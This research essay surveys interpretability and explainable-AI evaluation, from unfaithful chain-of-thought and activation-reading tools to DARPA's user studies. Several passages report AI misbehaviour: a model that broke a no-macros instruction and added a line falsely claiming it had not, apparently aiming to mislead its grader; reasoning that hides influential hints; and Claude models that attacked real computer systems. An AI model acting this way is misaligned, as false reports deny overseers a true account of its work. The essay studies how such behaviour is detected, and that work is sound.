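In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The researchers could tell that the hint mattered by asking the same question with and without it, which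 didn't require access to the models' internals. So an auditor who works only with outputs can sometimes show that a model's stated reasons are incomplete, provided the auditor already suspects what is missing.

Those models are now old, and the newest evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable, meaning less useful for spotting problems, than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can do more of the work internally doesn't need to write down as many steps, so neither result shows that the models are hiding anything.

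Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of what can be missed by looking only at a model's outputs. During training, the model Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without macros (reusable shortcuts in code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. NLA descriptions of its activations suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead whatever would grade the work, though it wrote none of this down. Anyone who compared the line with the program could see that it was false, but the activations added evidence about why it was there, which helps distinguish deception from a mistake.

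In the other example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. From the output alone, this could look like an attempt to deceive the user about the tool's result. The NLA descriptions suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote the number, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and these outweighed the tool's result.

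### How complete an explanation to aim for

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to understand a whole network well enough to be certain that it contained no deception. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from this goal. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress with experiments on current models.

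Nanda's team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better, but he doesn't think he learned much from it. The team learned more once they asked what people could do with the autoencoders. The autoencoders did worse than probes at detecting harmful prompts but were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Nanda now tries to test an idea on some objective task after about two weeks, because researchers can very easily fool themselves.

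The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits his argument well, since subtracting one direction was enough and a complete map of the network would not have helped at the time. But one success with a simple method can't show that a more complete understanding would be useless if researchers had it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, hopes for one complete method also faded because different teams that mapped the same model's features got different results.

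Cammarata, whose 2026 essay argued that most neurons have one main meaning, thinks the older goal of understanding the whole network may be within reach. In passages quoted by thezvi, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece researchers understand limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. Understanding the whole network might then be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He also argues that "deception" is probably too coarse a concept to search for directly, because deceptive behaviour may depend on many smaller parts that don't yet have names. He calls it "highly speculative" to hope that this approach could be most of what interpretability needs.

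Nanda and Cammarata disagree mainly about whether understanding more parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand. If it does, a long effort with few practical results could still prove useful. If it doesn't, researchers could label millions of neurons and still be unable to predict how the model will behave. Labelling more neurons can't settle this. A better test would be to find a task where a detailed map of neurons works better than a simple probe or a good set of questions. The evidence so far is modest, such as Shone and Dunlap's mixed results with hand-picked neurons. Nanda's position has more support for now, though most of the evidence comes from before the recent work on neurons.

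Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey writes that it used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does some basic research.

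Lindsey still wants to look inside the network. He thinks tools that read activations are becoming more urgent because he expects reading outputs and written reasoning to work less well as models improve. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including Claude models that attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the model's internal reasoning was when it acted. This is a reasonable argument for better inspection tools, but it doesn't show that the current ones are good enough. On the hardest AuditBench models, neither approach helped much.

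### Choosing and combining the methods

The better approach depends on what someone wants to know. Researchers can measure how often a system makes a certain kind of error, or whether it treats groups of people differently, by testing its outputs. If they know which internal property they want to detect and have labelled examples, they can use a linear probe, which takes little enough compute to run on large numbers of conversations. NLAs take too much compute for that and are better suited to examining a few puzzling conversations closely.

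Inspection is most useful when a model has done something strange and nobody knows why. Even then, auditors need to check its findings by other means, because an NLA can invent details. An auditor who only changes prompts has to guess which change to try. With both methods, the auditor can take a guess from the NLA and test it by changing the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an investigation into why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka, which seemed a likely cause. But NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne".

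In four other conversations, with answers in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also named the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever named another foreign language. The model seemed to persistently treat the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

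## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

AI researchers traced Claude's foreign-language answers to its training data. DARPA's programme was instead intended for end users, such as intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to rely on a system. A faithful explanation may not help them decide. Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that explanations have to be judged by how much they help people.

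### How DARPA planned to test explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the programme, with help from a team of psychologists. Its main measures of whether explanations worked were:

- **satisfaction**, or how complete, accurate and useful users say an explanation is
- **mental model**, or how well users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations
- **task performance**, or how well users do the job that the system is meant to support
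- **appropriate trust**, or whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to

Users can report their own satisfaction, but measuring the other three requires a task with right and wrong answers, because people can be mistaken about how well they understand a system.

The plan had users work under four conditions: with the explainable system giving no explanations, full explanations, or partial ones (to find out which parts mattered), and with a leading ordinary system that couldn't produce explanations. The ordinary system matters because an explainable one may perform worse at the task. Suppose analysts judge 70% of cases correctly with the ordinary system, 65% with the explainable system when its explanations are off, and 72% when they are on. The explanations add 7 points, but switching from the ordinary system to the explainable one gains only 2.

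In 2016, DARPA planned for every team working on the same kind of task to face common test problems in the second phase, and hoped that some of these problems might grow into an open international competition. In 2019, Gunning and Aha described problems that the developers and the evaluator selected, and did not mention common ones. Without common problems, readers cannot tell from the results whether deep explanation helped users more than model induction did.

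DARPA had also asked the psychologists for a computational model of explanation, software that would predict how well a given explanation would work. It seems to have dropped this requirement, since the 2019 schedule lists only a "theoretical model". Work on the original idea continued, however. In November 2020, *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) presented a mathematical model of how people learn about an AI system, developed with other researchers in the field.

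### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI), Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, a July 2021 presentation by the programme's manager, Turek. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment alone, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

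Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. Turek concluded that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse. Turek gave no effect sizes, and the only report cited for these conclusions covers the first phase.

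Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a system that detects collapsed lungs in medical images. The system explained a decision by showing examples chosen to teach the viewer why it had made that decision. Radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could identify the condition. This suggests that they had learned something about the system, although its answers may be easier to predict than the condition is to identify. The result doesn't show that their diagnoses improved.

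Druce and colleagues on the Charles River team measured performance directly. They recruited people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II and had them defend a base with two groups of five marines. Players could control both groups or hand one to an AI helper. The researchers had deliberately made the helper fail under specific conditions in about a third of the rounds. For example, it might stop fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

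Druce and colleagues found that, with explanations, players understood the helper better and scored more points together with it. They found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Some players used the explanation to work around a flaw in the helper, by using their own marines to lure enemies out of the quarter where it would fail.

This is the programme's clearest evidence that explanations can produce appropriate trust, but the explanations came from a causal model fitted to the helper's behaviour, not from its network. The flaws were also planted rules that could be stated in a sentence, and few real flaws are that simple. Players needed a guided tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and said what each one meant. Even then, some rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way. Others gave up on the helper after a few failures, or decided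 it was "scared of the big enemies".

### Trust in a car that takes advice

Berkeley's team in the programme built a driving system that could take advice as well as explain itself. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, describe how it works:

1. One network looks at the road and writes an observation, such as "the light is red".
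2. Another network turns the observation into a command, such as "the car is stopped".
3. A controller uses the command, the camera picture and the car's speed to plan the next three seconds of driving.

The sentences therefore influence the driving, unlike the bird explainer's sentences, which came after the classification. A person can also supply an observation the system missed. In a simulator, the car failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. Telling it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign" lowered its failure rate.

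Twenty people then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Explanations raised trust slightly, while seeing the car take advice raised it significantly. Turek presented this as one of the programme's main lessons.

The evidence is thin for such a general lesson. Kim and colleagues explain in the paper's *Supplemental Material* (2020) that ten people saw only the driving, while the other ten saw the explanations and how the car drove before and after advice. Some of the second group's extra trust may therefore have come from watching the car drive better. Nobody had to decide when to rely on the car. Higher trust in a car that misses red lights in the rain may not be an improvement.

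Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system even when its behavior stays the same. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a simulated driving study in which 232 participants rated a car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. This reaction is reasonable if the explanations report what the car perceived, because an error may mean that the car perceived the road incorrectly. But if a separate network writes the explanations, the mistake may be that network's alone, and passengers can't tell which has happened.

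### Can people predict what a model will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models predicted whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one test, students studied 16 of the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 again with explanations and made the predictions a second time. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

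Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME, if-then rules called anchors, and a series of edits that would flip the answer all work on any black box. The prototype method is a form of deep explanation, because it builds the explanation into the network. The network turns an input into a list of activations, z, and compares it with stored prototypes, p, that it learned during training:

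similarity = e^(−|z − p|²)

An exact match scores 1, and a squared distance of 2 scores about 0.14. The network picks the class of the most similar prototype and shows it to the user, along with the parts of the input that mattered most to the match. A composite explanation combined all four methods.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, new inputs | Change in accuracy, edited inputs | Rating, film reviews (1–7) | Rating, income records (1–7) |
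|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| edits that flip the answer | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| prototypes | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| composite | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, and only the 9.5-point gain for prototypes is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of data, LIME also significantly improved predictions about income, by 11.3 points. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one if no explanation helped. With so few students, the study could also have missed real benefits.

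An explanation can be correct and still not help. In one example, the model rated a review positive, and the anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. An edited version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. The anchor described only what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help students predict the model's answer when the word was removed. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

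The ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Students gave prototypes the lowest rating for income records, although this was the only method that significantly improved predictions about edited inputs. They rated the composite highly, but it didn't reliably improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal also checked individual responses and found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly. So a developer who chooses between explanations by user preference could easily choose one that doesn't help users.

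### When saliency maps help

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment on saliency maps, with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's answers, and usually a map for each, then predicted the model's answers to seven new images without maps. The researchers measured a method's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of participants who trained with its maps by the accuracy of those who trained without maps.

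The researchers chose three tasks, each with a different model. One model told huskies from wolves but relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third was an ordinary image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the test with huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM's maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers in the last round, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped significantly. Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, yet it did better here than plain gradients and integrated gradients, which use the model's internals.

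The methods ranked differently for the leaves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, while Grad-CAM and occlusion didn't. Only SmoothGrad helped on both tasks. For the foxes, none of the six methods worked better than training without maps.

Colin and colleagues then tried to find out why the maps hadn't helped with the foxes. The fox maps scored about as well on a standard test of faithfulness as the maps for the other tasks. Among the tasks where maps helped, methods with higher faithfulness scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still has to guess what about the ears the model is using, whereas there is much less to guess when a map highlights the snow behind a wolf.

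The faithfulness score came from removing highlighted pixels and is only a proxy for faithfulness, so these results don't show that faithfulness is unimportant. The result for failures also comes from just one pair of animals, although Colin and colleagues cite earlier work that found no benefit on the same kind of images.

As a control, some participants saw maps of what naturally draws the eye in a picture, which contained no information about the model. Their scores were 0.95, 1.02 (for the leaves) and 0.94, where 1 means no effect. Colin and colleagues concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but any harm was small and didn't appear for the leaves.

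### Agreeing with people is not the same as helping them

Some recent research described as "human-centred" doesn't test whether explanations help people do anything better. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) proposes an automatic score for explanation methods. The score compares a model's performance after removing the inputs that a method ranks least important with its performance after removing those ranked most important. A good method should produce a large gap.

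To validate the score on film reviews, they compared the words each method highlighted with an existing list of words that people had rated from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Integrated gradients had the highest automatic score (0.92) and the highest correlation with the list (0.65). Layer-wise relevance propagation had the lowest of both (0.79 and 0.58). The methods ranked in the same order on both measures, but two of the four were mathematically identical in this test, and three distinct methods would match in order by chance one time in six.

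No participants used the explanations, so the comparison measures plausibility, not usefulness. The study's results show how the two can differ. Integrated gradients highlighted "7" as positive more consistently than any other word, presumably because reviewers were giving films 7 out of 10, but the list gives "7" a score of zero. An explanation that left out "7" would agree better with the list, but anyone using it to predict the model's answers would be missing one of the model's most important clues.

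### From end users to developers and auditors

By 2021, the audience for explanations had grown. Turek's presentation lists developers and regulators alongside end users. End users want help with a decision, or a justification for one already made. Developers need finer detail to fix the system, and regulators need to know whether its pattern of decisions is defensible and meets the rules.

The evidence that explanations help developers includes many success stories but few controlled experiments. For example, Zeiler and Fergus improved a classifier after looking at reconstructions of its activations, but nobody measured how a similar team would have done without the reconstructions. Colin and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves comes closer, since it tested whether people could find a hidden bias, which is part of a developer's job. However, the participants were members of the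 public, and Colin and colleagues caution that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the picture. The tool alters images until the classifier makes a mistake. The alterations give clues to the trigger, and the user can cut out a suspicious patch and test whether it causes the same mistake in other images. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated systems working alone. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tool and how much from having a person look.

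The most direct evidence on whether explanations help human auditors comes from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but it had only four teams, too few to measure how much the explanations helped.

In newer auditing experiments, an AI agent often receives the explanation, which makes large experiments much easier to run. Hase and Bansal analysed 39 user tests, whereas AuditBench ran more than 11,000 audits. But even if an agent makes good use of thousands of feature activations, a person may not be able to.

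The evidence is weakest for regulators. Turek describes what they need from an explanation but reports no experiment in which regulators used one to reach a decision.
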